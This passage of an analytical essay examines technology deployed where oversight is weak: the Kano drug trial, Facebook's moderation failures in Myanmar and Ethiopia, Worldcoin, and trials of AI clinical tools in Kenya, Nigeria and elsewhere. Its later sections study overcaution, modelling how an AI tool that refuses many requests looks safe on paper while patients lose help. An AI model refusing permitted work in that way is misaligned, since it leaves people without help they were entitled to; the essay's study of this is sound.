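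One reply is that the company can usually run a better trial instead of choosing between a worse trial and none. The philosopher Joe Horton imagines a rescuer who could save two children from a collapsing building, but only by suffering terrible harm. He may stay outside, but if he goes in and could save both children with no further harm to himself, he must not save only one. The same reasoning lets a company stay out of a country but not run a worse trial there when a better one would cost little more. The 2001 dispute supports this reply. The company had planned a placebo trial on the assumption that the parents' alternative was no trial, but after protests it ran a better one, testing its drug against an existing treatment.

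Jeremy Snyder, another philosopher, replies differently to Wertheimer. He argues that everyone has a general duty to help people in need, with some freedom to choose whom to help. Once a company deals with particular people, though, it owes help to them, and it can't meet that duty by giving money to a hospital elsewhere. Others doubt that it is fair to measure benefit against people's starting point, since people may accept very little because an injustice has left them with nothing.

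In *Ethical Issues in Clinical Trials in Third World Countries*, Brock (2002) rejects the claim that a good offer coerces a poor patient. Brock thinks assuring participants of future care is a better remedy for exploitation than promising to make the drug generally available in their country, because it does more for the participants.

Horton's reply is the most useful for AI because its strength depends on the cost of the safeguard. A developer that offers a chatbot in a country without a regulator may benefit patients there, but that does not excuse it from keeping a register of errors if doing so is cheap. The reply is weaker when a safeguard is so expensive that the developer would leave rather than pay for it.

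### The rules that followed

The dispute soon turned to the wording of research codes. Lurie and Wolfe (1999), in *Letter in the Lancet Responding to an Article on HIV/AIDS Prevention Trials*, warned of attempts to weaken the Declaration of Helsinki and to rewrite the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a body that works with the World Health Organization.

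The critics mostly won the argument over placebos. The current Declaration of Helsinki, revised in October 2024, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may use a placebo or something less effective only for compelling scientific reasons, and only if participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. HIV infection is irreversible, so the trials of the 1990s would be hard to defend under this text. The 2016 CIOMS guidelines are similar and allow only a minor increase above minimal risk. They also entitle people injured by research to free treatment and compensation.

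Other parts of the 2024 revision would have applied directly to the Kano trial. Ethics committees in both the sponsor's country and the host country must approve an international trial. The revision's principles still hold during public health emergencies. Before a trial begins, sponsors and researchers must arrange for participants to keep receiving a treatment that proves beneficial if they still need it, unless an ethics committee approves an exception.

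The FDA, by contrast, stopped requiring foreign trials to follow the Declaration in 2008 and adopted an industry standard called good clinical practice. A company must still show that an independent committee reviewed the trial and that participants gave informed consent, and the FDA must be able to inspect the site. But the standard lacks the Declaration's limit on placebos.

European officials call it "ethics dumping" when researchers move work that would be unacceptable at home to a country with weaker rules. An EU-funded project published a code of conduct in 2018 that requires local ethics review wherever possible. The code also sets a uniform standard for environmental protection and animal welfare by requiring researchers to follow their home country's rules when the host country's are weaker. The European Commission applies the code to research it funds.

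### How well the research codes work

Limited evidence suggests that few people check whether researchers follow these rules. In 2010 the inspector general of the US health department found that 80 percent of the applications the FDA approved in 2008 for new drugs and biological products included foreign trial data, but that the FDA had inspected 0.7 percent of foreign trial sites, compared with 1.9 percent of domestic ones. The promise of later access is also weak. Jennifer Miller and colleagues (2021) followed 34 drugs that the FDA approved in 2012 and 2014, and found that five years after approval only five were approved in every country that had hosted their trials.

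Local review is often understaffed. *Ethics, emergencies and Ebola clinical trials* (2015) warned that many African countries lacked the staff to review and monitor complex trials, and cited Kano as the kind of abuse that could recur. The Kano scandal helped persuade scholars that Nigeria needed ethical oversight of medical research, according to *Developing a master of science in health research ethics program* (2025). But northern Nigeria still has few ethics committees, and reviews there take many months to a year. Such delays make it tempting to skip review during an epidemic.

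The codes have been more useful after something went wrong. The Nigerian panel judged Pfizer's trial against the Declaration of Helsinki, and the American appeals court cited the Declaration when it revived the families' lawsuit. The Declaration gave the families a standard to appeal to, but only after a newspaper had uncovered the trial and lawyers had taken the case.

### How an AI deployment differs from a trial

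Even the Kano trial had a protocol, a plan that fixed in advance who would get what treatment and how the researchers would judge it. Most AI products have no equivalent. The protocol let the Nigerian panel identify "serious deviations" in the care of two children. One was a ten-year-old girl who stayed on trovafloxacin for three days as her condition worsened, and died without receiving any other antibiotic.

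A trial also requires consent, enrols a limited number of people and ends. Many trials have a monitoring board, a group of independent experts who see the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. Partway through a trial in Thailand, researchers dropped the shortest zidovudine course after an interim analysis. They could do this because they had tested the babies and knew which course each mother and baby had received.

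The medicine chatbot in the provincial clinic has none of these safeguards. Nobody has set the number of wrong doses at which it would be withdrawn. Parents may not know that no one has tested it in their language. The developer can change the model overnight, the number of users has no limit, and nobody phones to ask whether the child recovered. If the chatbot injures one child in 10,000, 200 families might use it without an injury, but two million families would suffer about 200 injuries.

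The comparison with drug trials is limited because a trial's main purpose is to produce knowledge, while a parent who asks a chatbot about a dose wants help. If every software update came with a consent form, people would soon click through without reading it. An established product is more like a medicine already on sale, which doctors prescribe without enrolling anyone in research. But a medicine normally goes on sale only after trials and a regulator's approval. When a chatbot has had neither, and the developer will learn from complaints whether it works in Hausa, the first patients to use it are in effect test subjects. Some researchers run proper trials of AI tools in clinics, but most deployments don't start with one.

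A developer could adopt parts of a drug trial without running a full one. It could start with only as many clinics as it can follow up, decide beforehand which errors would make it stop, and let an outside doctor see the results. It would also have to state what it is comparing the chatbot with. If it claims that the chatbot is better than no advice, it needs local evidence. The Bangkok researchers tested that kind of claim with a placebo group.

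### AI products tested on less protected people

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue that technology companies have already repeated the pattern of unethical trials abroad by "beta-testing" unfinished systems on populations with little legal protection. They call this a form of ethics dumping. Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They write that it developed and tested tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election before using them in Britain and the United States, and that it chose the two countries partly for their weaker data protection laws.

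The company did work on those elections, but it is less clear what it tested there. Much of what the public knows about its Kenyan work comes from executives boasting to a reporter who posed as a client. The British data protection authority later examined the company's methods and found that they were mostly well-known techniques using common software. The example is better evidence that the company worked where privacy law was weak than that it tested a new and powerful AI system there.

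Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a better documented case. Before its public launch, the project scanned the irises of roughly half a million people in 24 countries, 14 of them developing, and used the data to train the AI that tells one person's eyes from another's. In a 2022 investigation for *MIT Technology Review*, Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi reported that recruiters used deceptive marketing and offered cash and other rewards, and that the project collected more personal data than it acknowledged and did not obtain meaningful informed consent.

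Participants got something they wanted, and many agreed willingly, so Wertheimer's puzzle applies here too. Kenya's High Court nevertheless ruled in May 2025 that Worldcoin had collected Kenyans' biometric data unlawfully, without adequately assessing the risks and by using an offer of cryptocurrency to induce consent. It ordered the project to delete the data under the supervision of Kenya's data protection commissioner. The court could do so because Kenya had passed a data protection law in 2019. People whom the project scanned in a country without such a law would have found it much harder to get their data deleted.

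## What did social media moderation show in countries with little staff and little law?

A company can have the same rules in every country and still leave people in some of them almost unprotected. Facebook's ban on attacking ethnic groups applied everywhere, but enforcing it took staff who could read the posts, and the company had hardly any in Myanmar. People there used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, before and during a military campaign that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. A few years later, Facebook posts named Tigrayans as enemies during a civil war in Ethiopia, and the son of a murdered professor is now suing the company in Kenya.

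### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2012 only 1.1 percent of people in Myanmar used the internet. In 2014 foreign mobile operators entered the market, the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to under two, and many people bought phones with Facebook already installed. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million users there, about a third of the population, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, published that August. Marzuki Darusman, who chaired a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told reporters that in the country "social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media", Time reported.

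Almost nobody at Facebook could read what users in Myanmar wrote. In 2014 the company had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor based in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. A contractor's office in Manila also handled posts from Myanmar, but its reviewers worked in English. One person who worked there told Reuters that when reviewers didn't understand a post, they said so and left it to Facebook. Facebook could have afforded more reviewers, since its profit in 2017 was $15.9 billion.

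Software could not make up for the shortage of staff. Facebook relies on classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. A classifier needs many examples in each language. Burmese was also difficult because many phones in Myanmar stored text in a local encoding called Zawgyi, while others used the international standard, Unicode, so the same slur could reach a classifier as two different strings of characters. A Facebook official acknowledged to Reuters that the company's systems had difficulty with Burmese script because of the way fonts display it.

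Facebook had plenty of warning. In July 2014 a false rumour of rape spread on the platform and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. Activists and researchers say they warned the company for years. According to Reuters, some of them complained to Facebook employees in a private group on the platform that reporting a post took too many steps.

### What Facebook admitted and what remains unproven

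The UN mission published its findings on 27 August 2018. It said that senior generals should face prosecution for genocide and called Facebook's response to hate speech "slow and ineffective", Silicon Republic reported. The mission also recommended that platforms base their moderation on international human rights law, according to Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*. On the same day, Facebook banned accounts in Myanmar and admitted that it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018).

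Facebook had meanwhile commissioned a study of its own conduct in Myanmar from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) used a method based on the UN Guiding Principles, but BSR, not Facebook, controlled the text. When Facebook released the assessment in November, Warofka (2018), a Facebook manager, accepted its conclusion that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to keep people from using the platform to incite violence (*Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*). News outlets treated this as a confession. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne" and argued that it admitted less than the coverage suggested.

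None of these documents establishes how much of the violence Facebook caused, though the evidence that the army used the platform is strong. According to The Jakarta Post (2024), a second UN body, which collects evidence for criminal trials, studied 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017, the months around the army's campaign. It found clear evidence that the military had secretly run them as a network to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya. This establishes the army's intent but not the effect of the posts. Darusman's often-quoted remark about social media's "determining role" is also narrower than it sounds, because he went on to say that it had contributed to "acrimony and dissension and conflict". The mission's final report left open how far the posts had led to real violence and called for an independent examination.

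An army can burn villages without Facebook. The posts may have mattered more by persuading the public to accept the campaign or neighbours to join in, but nobody has a comparison showing how many Rohingya would have lived if Facebook had removed the posts. Whatever that number is, the company failed, because it had a rule against such posts, people had told it for years that others were breaking the rule, and it had two people who could check.

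The army's role also makes Myanmar a poor example of a country that merely lacked a regulator. Any local authority would have belonged to a state whose army was running the pages, so a company that followed only local law would have been very unlikely to receive an order to close them.

### How Facebook ranked countries

In 2021 former Facebook employee Frances Haugen gave news organisations a large collection of internal documents known as the Facebook Papers. According to Platformer's *The tier list*, staff responsible for preventing harm met at the end of 2019 to decide which countries would get extra protection around coming elections. They sorted the world's countries into tiers, with the United States, India and Brazil in "tier zero". For those three, Facebook set up "war rooms" to watch the network continuously, built dashboards to analyse activity and alerted local election officials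 to problems. Most countries were in the lowest tier, where the company planned to act on election material only if moderators escalated it.

Axios' *Live list* (2021) counts Myanmar among the countries without protection, but the ranking concerned extra measures for elections, not ordinary moderation. Facebook had hired many Burmese speakers by then, so the ranking should not be read to mean that it did nothing there.

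The documents also contained a figure on spending. The New York Times reported in October 2021 that Facebook assigned 87 percent of its budget for time spent on classifying misinformation to the United States and 13 percent to the rest of the world, although North America had only about 10 percent of daily users. Per user, that works out as roughly 60 times as much:

(87 ÷ 10) ÷ (13 ÷ 90) ≈ 60

The figure covers one kind of moderation work. Facebook replied that it was incomplete because it excluded third-party fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. Counting them would narrow the gap, but would close it only if they did a very large amount of work.

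Facebook's more general defence was that it had spent $13 billion on safety and had more than 40,000 people working on it, according to The Daily Beast's *These Are the Most Damning Bits From ‘The Facebook Papers’*. Those are worldwide totals, so they don't show how Facebook divided the money, which was the complaint. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that journalists were using leaked documents selectively "to paint a false picture of our company", according to Democracy Now! (2021). Haugen did choose what to copy, and an internal memo may record only one employee's view. But Facebook could have corrected any false picture by publishing its spending by country.

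### The murder of Meareg Amare

When the company Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, Ethiopia was almost a year into a war between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). Ethiopian media barely covered the areas of fighting, and people used Facebook to share news about those areas, according to expert briefings cited by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions.

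That month, posts on Facebook identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as Tigrayan and linked him to the TPLF. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that users called him a "snake" and some urged others to act quickly, before the posts warned him. His son Abrham Meareg reported two posts that gave his father's location. On 3 November, men followed the professor home and shot him dead outside. According to allAfrica, Facebook had not removed either post by then.

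Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International in Kenya, joined him as a claimant and says that false posts calling him a TPLF agent have made it unsafe for him to go home. The third claimant is the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They want two compensation funds totalling £1.8 billion, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). Foxglove, a British group that supports the claimants, reports in its update *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* that they also want an apology, enough moderators in the relevant languages and changes to how Facebook promotes posts.

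These are still allegations. A connection is plausible because the posts named one man and gave his location, and he was murdered within weeks. A court would have to decide whether the killers acted because of the posts and whether removing the posts in time would have saved him. Amnesty International (2023) went further and concluded that Meta had contributed to serious abuses against Tigrayans generally. Amnesty is also an interested party in the Kenyan case.

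### The lawsuit in Kenya

Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it is a Delaware company with no employees in Kenya, that the events happened in Ethiopia, and that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in California courts. The claimants replied that the moderation had taken place in Nairobi, where a contractor, Sama, reviewed posts from much of sub-Saharan Africa. Meta told the court that Sama had stopped this work in March 2023, three months after the claimants filed the case.

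In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), a judge of the High Court of Kenya refused Meta's request on 3 April, reasoning that a court should strike out a case only when it is plainly hopeless and that the two sides disputed the facts on which Meta relied. The judge also held that a Kenyan court may examine whether decisions that moderators made in Kenya affected people's rights in other countries. The judge found the case important enough for a panel of at least three judges. One question for the panel is whether there is "intentional algorithmic bias and discriminatory AI for different geographical regions". That comes close to asking whether a company may lawfully protect people less in some places than in others.

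The ruling decided only that the case could proceed, and Meta appealed. In July 2026 Foxglove expected a result within months. By November the claimants were asking the High Court to admit new evidence, and the court set a hearing on Meta's objections for 12 November. Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. Nearly four years after the claimants filed the case, no court had decided whether Meta had done anything wrong.

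The contractor's office in Nairobi was central to the ruling. Had Meta used moderators in Dublin or Manila instead, the claimants would have found it harder to bring the case in Kenya. Employing fewer people in a region may therefore reduce a company's legal risk there as well as its costs.

### Why the failures recurred

Facebook had the most reason to spend money where it earned the most or where a government could punish it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle claims by nearly all US states that it had designed its platforms to addict children. It denied wrongdoing but accepted new limits on how teenagers in the United States use Facebook and Instagram, according to Reuters' *Meta settlement opens new front in global fight over social media harm* (2026). Australia's communications minister responded that the companies had the tools to protect young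 people and had "chosen not to use them". X made a similar choice when it restricted some of Grok's images only where they were illegal.

Revenue only partly explains which countries Facebook prioritized. It put India and Brazil in its highest tier, though it earned far less per user there than in the United States. Both countries have very large numbers of users and closely watched elections. Facebook had less reason to prioritize smaller countries with neither, such as Myanmar, even when their politics were dangerous.

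Language made this worse because much of the cost of moderation doesn't depend on the number of users. A company needs about as many labelled examples to train a Burmese classifier as to train one for a language with ten times as many speakers, so moderation costs more per Burmese user.

With little staff or software, Facebook depended on outsiders who happened to know someone at the company. In September 2017, chain messages on its Messenger service warned Buddhists in Myanmar of an attack by Muslims, and warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. Zuckerberg later cited Facebook's response as an example of its systems working. In an open letter in April 2018, six organisations in Myanmar replied that they had found the messages themselves and emailed the company, after the messages had circulated for three days. Abrham Meareg, by contrast, reported posts about his father, but Facebook did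 not remove them in time.

Compensation has been even slower than moderation. Rohingya refugees sued Facebook for $150 billion in late 2021, more than four years after the army's campaign began.

### Local partners and crisis measures

Almost a year before the war in Ethiopia, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for Ethiopian organisations to report dangerous posts. Meta has a similar scheme, in which selected local organisations, called trusted partners, report posts directly to the company. The partners know things a distant reviewer doesn't, such as which nickname is an insult or which village a threat refers to.

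The channel is useful only if someone at the company acts on the reports. According to Gathimba, Ethiopian partners complained that Meta was complacent, and one said staff had told them they were not "arbiters of truth". Internews, a media charity and trusted partner, surveyed 24 partners for its 2023 report *Safety at Stake*. It found that partners in Ukraine could expect an answer within 72 hours, while reports about the Tigray war could go unanswered for months. Meta objected that so few partners could not represent the whole scheme. The survey is small, but the contrast suggests that the partners' knowledge was not the main obstacle, since Meta could respond quickly when it gave a country priority.

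Companies can also change the platform itself in an emergency, for example by showing inflammatory posts to fewer people. Facebook took such steps in the United States after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The claimants in Kenya want the court to order the same for their region, according to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025). These measures require less knowledge of the language than judging each post. But they leave the posts online, and a post that gives a man's address is dangerous even if only a few of his neighbours see it. There is little public evidence on whether these measures prevent violence.

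In Myanmar, Facebook mainly responded by hiring reviewers, and by November 2018 it had 99 who worked in Burmese, or about one for every 180,000 users. Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* reports that Facebook said it had found 63 percent of the hate speech it removed there before anyone complained, up from 13 percent at the end of 2017. Facebook (2018) reported acting on about 64,000 items in the third quarter of that year. Two reviewers could not have handled that many, so the hiring must have made a difference.

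The 63 percent is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed, not of all the hate speech on the platform, so it does not show how much stayed online. If users published 10,000 hateful posts and the company removed 100, 63 of which its software had found, the figure would be 63 percent with 9,900 posts still online. Reuters collected more than 1,000 hateful posts, comments and images from Myanmar, and the vast majority were online in early August 2018, in the middle of the quarter that Facebook's figure covers.

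Hate speech has continued since the new staff were hired. Human Rights Myanmar monitored Facebook, Telegram and TikTok for a year and identified 612 posts containing actionable hate speech (*A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, 2026). One organisation's count can't show whether there is more or less hate speech than in 2017. To measure progress, someone would have to check a random sample of Burmese posts each year for rule violations, and only the company has all the posts to sample from.

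### What carries over to AI models

AI developers have almost the same incentives as social media companies. They also earn more from a customer in Berlin than from one in Lagos, which may help explain why AI systems' refusals are weaker in some African languages.

AI harms are harder for outsiders to find than harms on social media. Journalists and UN investigators could document what happened in Myanmar because much of the hatred was on public pages, some of which they studied years later. A medicine chatbot's answers are private, and a parent may not realise that a dose was wrong, whereas Abrham Meareg could see which posts to report. Grok's images caused a scandal within days largely because X published them.

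Outsiders can put test questions to a chatbot before anyone is hurt, an advantage they lacked with Facebook. If the clinic allowed it, a nurse in Lagos could ask a hundred questions in Yoruba about children's doses and check the answers in an afternoon. Testing Facebook's moderation this way would have meant posting hate speech to see whether anyone took it down.

Correcting a fault can also be much cheaper for an AI developer than for a social media company. Facebook had to keep paying people to read new Burmese posts, because removing one post did not deal with later ones. A developer can correct a shared model for every country at once, including those too small to justify their own staff. This weakens the commercial reason for neglecting small markets, provided someone tells the developer about the fault.

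The correction may still miss some patients. It may not work in Hausa, a clinic may stay on an older version, and a developer can't update downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Updates can also spread new faults. If one makes the model worse at children's doses in Hausa, every Hausa-speaking clinic that uses the new version gets the fault on the same day.

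## When do stricter safeguards leave people worse off?

Stricter safeguards leave people worse off when they block help that prevents more harm than it causes and people have no equally good alternative. This is a particular danger in countries without an AI regulator, because many of them also have few doctors, lawyers and teachers. The best evidence comes from clinics in Africa, where AI tools have reduced mistakes in health workers' notes but have not clearly made patients healthier.

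### What a refusal costs

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the OECD average, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Suppose a developer trains its model to answer every question about how much medicine to give a child by telling the parent to see a doctor. A parent in Berlin loses an afternoon, but a parent in a provincial town without a doctor may lose a day's wages and the bus fare, or guess the dose. Similarly, a chatbot that declines to give legal advice doesn't help a tenant who has a week to answer an eviction notice and can't afford a lawyer.

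Harm from refusals is rarely recorded. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the family can point to the answer, but hardly anyone will connect a child's death to a chatbot's refusal to say that a fever with a stiff neck is an emergency. A developer that judges its safeguards only by complaints will therefore tend to make its chatbot refuse too often.

WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which withholding an AI tool could have harmed a patient. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients without a doctor present, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She credits an AI tool that checks her work with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Without it, she said, "that child would have just gone home." If the developer had withheld the tool from Kenya as a precaution, nobody would have counted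 the missed diagnosis as an AI incident.

Outsiders may also compare the tool with the best care available anywhere, as critics of the HIV trials did, while a nurse working alone would compare it with her unaided judgement. But this argument for access assumes that the tool does more good than harm, and someone has to measure whether it does.

### Fewer mistakes in the notes

The tool Njeri used, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks a clinical officer's notes during the visit, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the officer, who still makes the decision.

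*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits to 15 of these clinics. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinical officers access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

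When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60 percent of those called did not respond. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is a reason to want independent results too.

One patient in each group died. For officers without access, Penda ran the tool silently and recorded alerts that nobody saw, including several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain who later died. In the group with access, the tool recommended oxygen for an infant who also died, but the alerts were unreliable in the first weeks and the officer may never have seen them. Penda's reviewers thought correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths, and they found no safety report in which its advice had actively caused harm.

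### What happened to the patients

The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, published in 2026, tested whether patients did better when their officers had the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officers did not.

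The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups of officers saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The uncertainty interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial can't show that the tool helped. In absolute terms, the estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

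The notes did improve, and reviewers more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Better notes may not have led to better health because about 98 percent of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, which left little to improve. Penda also audits its clinics and trains its staff, so a worse-run clinic might gain more, but it might gain less if it had no laboratory or medicines to act on the advice.

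Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. This is reassuring only about common harms, because detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

### Why good notes can mislead

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ratings of care depend on who gives them. The study took place in Kano, the Nigerian city where Pfizer tested Trovan. Health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both versions without knowing which was the revised one.

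The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and said the comments improved care in 95 percent of cases. The doctors, however, found errors in 64 percent of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans omitted necessary medicines slightly less often but included more useless tests, about ten per 100 patients instead of eight.

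Three more highly trained doctors read the notes for 59 of these patients without meeting them, and found errors about 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The doctors who had met these patients saw no clear improvement. Doctors who only read notes can judge only what the notes contain, and a language model may improve the notes without correcting what the health worker failed to notice. The doctors who read the notes may also have been right about some long-term benefits, especially for patients with high blood pressure. Either way, the 16 percent reduction in Nairobi came from doctors reading notes, so it may overstate the improvement in care.

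Studies that use written questions measure patients' health even less directly. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6 percent for those using conventional resources. All of them had 20 hours of training in how to use AI, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial. The model alone scored higher than the doctors who used it, but doctors did better than the model in 31 percent of cases, which involved warning signs and context that it missed.

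Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians (*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*). CHW Central (2026) reports that the models' answers were generally better and far cheaper, though slightly worse in the local language. But according to The Borgen Project, the study simulated a health worker who phones for advice and accepts the first response, and real consultations often involve several exchanges.

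Even less is known about patients who consult a chatbot on their own, as the mother with the paracetamol syrup did. *Designing conversational intelligence* reviewed 15 studies of chatbots for pregnant women and their partners and reported average acceptability scores of 85 to 94 percent, but whether people like a chatbot is a poor measure of whether its advice was right. The trials in Nairobi don't fill this gap either, because patients there dealt with a trained clinical officer rather than directly with the model.

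The Kenyan and Pakistani studies all used GPT-4o, which newer models have long outperformed. They probably give better advice, but that would not have solved one of Penda's main problems, that its officers often ignored good advice.

### How often the advice was harmful

An earlier version of AI Consult gave harmful advice fairly often. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had asked that version for a full consultation. They found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, most often for an inappropriate medicine, and 67 of these recommendations influenced the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool reduced a risk already in the officer's notes, fully in 67 visits and partly in 51.

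Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice. Reviewers rated 37 of the 115 recommendations as major safety concerns, and a later audit found that most of these were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already chosen. More worryingly, officers adopted 58 percent of the harmful recommendations but only about 22 percent of the beneficial ones. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how the officers would have done without the tool.

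### Gains and losses in 1,000 visits

An invented example shows how a stricter tool can be safer on paper and worse for patients. In 1,000 clinic visits, a tool prevents 60 errors and causes 10. The developer then releases a strict version that refuses to help in 40 percent of visits and causes half as many errors per visit in the rest. Alternatively, it leaves the tool as it is and pays for monitoring that catches half of the errors the tool causes before they reach the patient. The net gain is:

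net gain = share of visits served × (errors prevented − errors caused per 1,000 visits served)

| Version | Visits served | Errors prevented | Errors caused | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 1,000 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Strict version | 600 | 36 | 3 | 33 |
| Original tool with monitoring | 1,000 | 60 | 5 | 55 |

The strict version would have the best record in an incident register, with only three errors attributed to it. But in the other 400 visits, clinicians make 24 errors that the original tool would have prevented, and nobody blames the tool for those.

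Some refusals are still worthwhile. A version of the tool that halves the errors it causes can refuse up to about 9 percent of visits before it does less good than the original. It does better if it refuses the visits where it is most likely to cause errors. If half of the errors the original causes occurred in 50 visits with newborns, a tool that refused only those visits would prevent about 57 errors and cause five, a net gain of 52.

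The table also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that each error the tool causes does as much damage as four of those it prevents. The original tool's net gain then falls to 20, below the strict version's 24. Monitoring still does best, at 40. The strict and monitored versions are equally safe per visit, so the one that serves more patients is better as long as the tool does more good than harm.

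The early version of AI Consult had a worse balance of benefit and harm than the invented tool. Its figures work out to about 80 visits per 1,000 in which it reduced a risk and 46 in which its harmful advice influenced the notes, a net gain of 34. A strict version with the same 40 percent refusal rate would also gain about 34, and monitoring would raise the gain to 57. These counts are only a rough guide because they mix full and partial effects, but they suggest that the case against refusals is much weaker for a tool that often does harm. Without local data, a developer can't tell whether its tool is one of these.

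### Restricting access and adding protection

Refusing requests, geoblocking and withdrawing a service restrict access, and they mainly hurt users, who go without help. Safeguards that add protection, such as follow-up calls, a pharmacist's check and compensation, cost the company money. A company under pressure to be careful therefore has a reason to choose restrictions, which are cheap, reduce its legal risk and may look responsible to the public.

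If the compensating standard only required companies to be more cautious where oversight is missing, they could meet it in ways that leave patients worse off. It makes more sense to ask for added protection first, and for restrictions only where that protection fails. Companies may resist because monitoring is expensive. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues see no clear reason for companies to take on such work unless a regulator makes them.

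Penda's experience suggests that such work can increase a tool's benefits as well as limit its harms. At the start of the 2025 study, officers left red alerts unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, whether or not they could see them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed each officer how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others. The tool's reduction in treatment errors grew from 4 percent, which could have been chance, to 13 percent. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, though the officers were also getting used to the tool.

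A human check protects people only if the person catches mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan planted errors in the AI advice for three of six written cases. Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower than doctors whose advice had no planted errors, even though all had trained in judging AI output. In Kano, health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the comments that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. A developer that relies on "the clinician decides" as its safeguard should first test whether clinicians notice when the tool is wrong.

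Safeguards can also reduce access to care if they make visits longer. In the 2025 study, the typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At that pace, an officer working eight hours sees about 29 patients instead of 37. In the later trial, the typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay is avoidable. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. These figures exclude engineering and staff costs, but they suggest a clinic could afford some checking without raising its prices much.

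### Who should choose between the risks

Patients bear the risk, so they have a strong claim to choose, but they usually can't tell whether the advice was good. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 percent of people who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones, probably because the first group was satisfied with getting the medicine they wanted. To choose sensibly, patients need someone to tell them how often the tool is wrong. They also can't consent on behalf of other people to risks such as the spread of antibiotic resistance.

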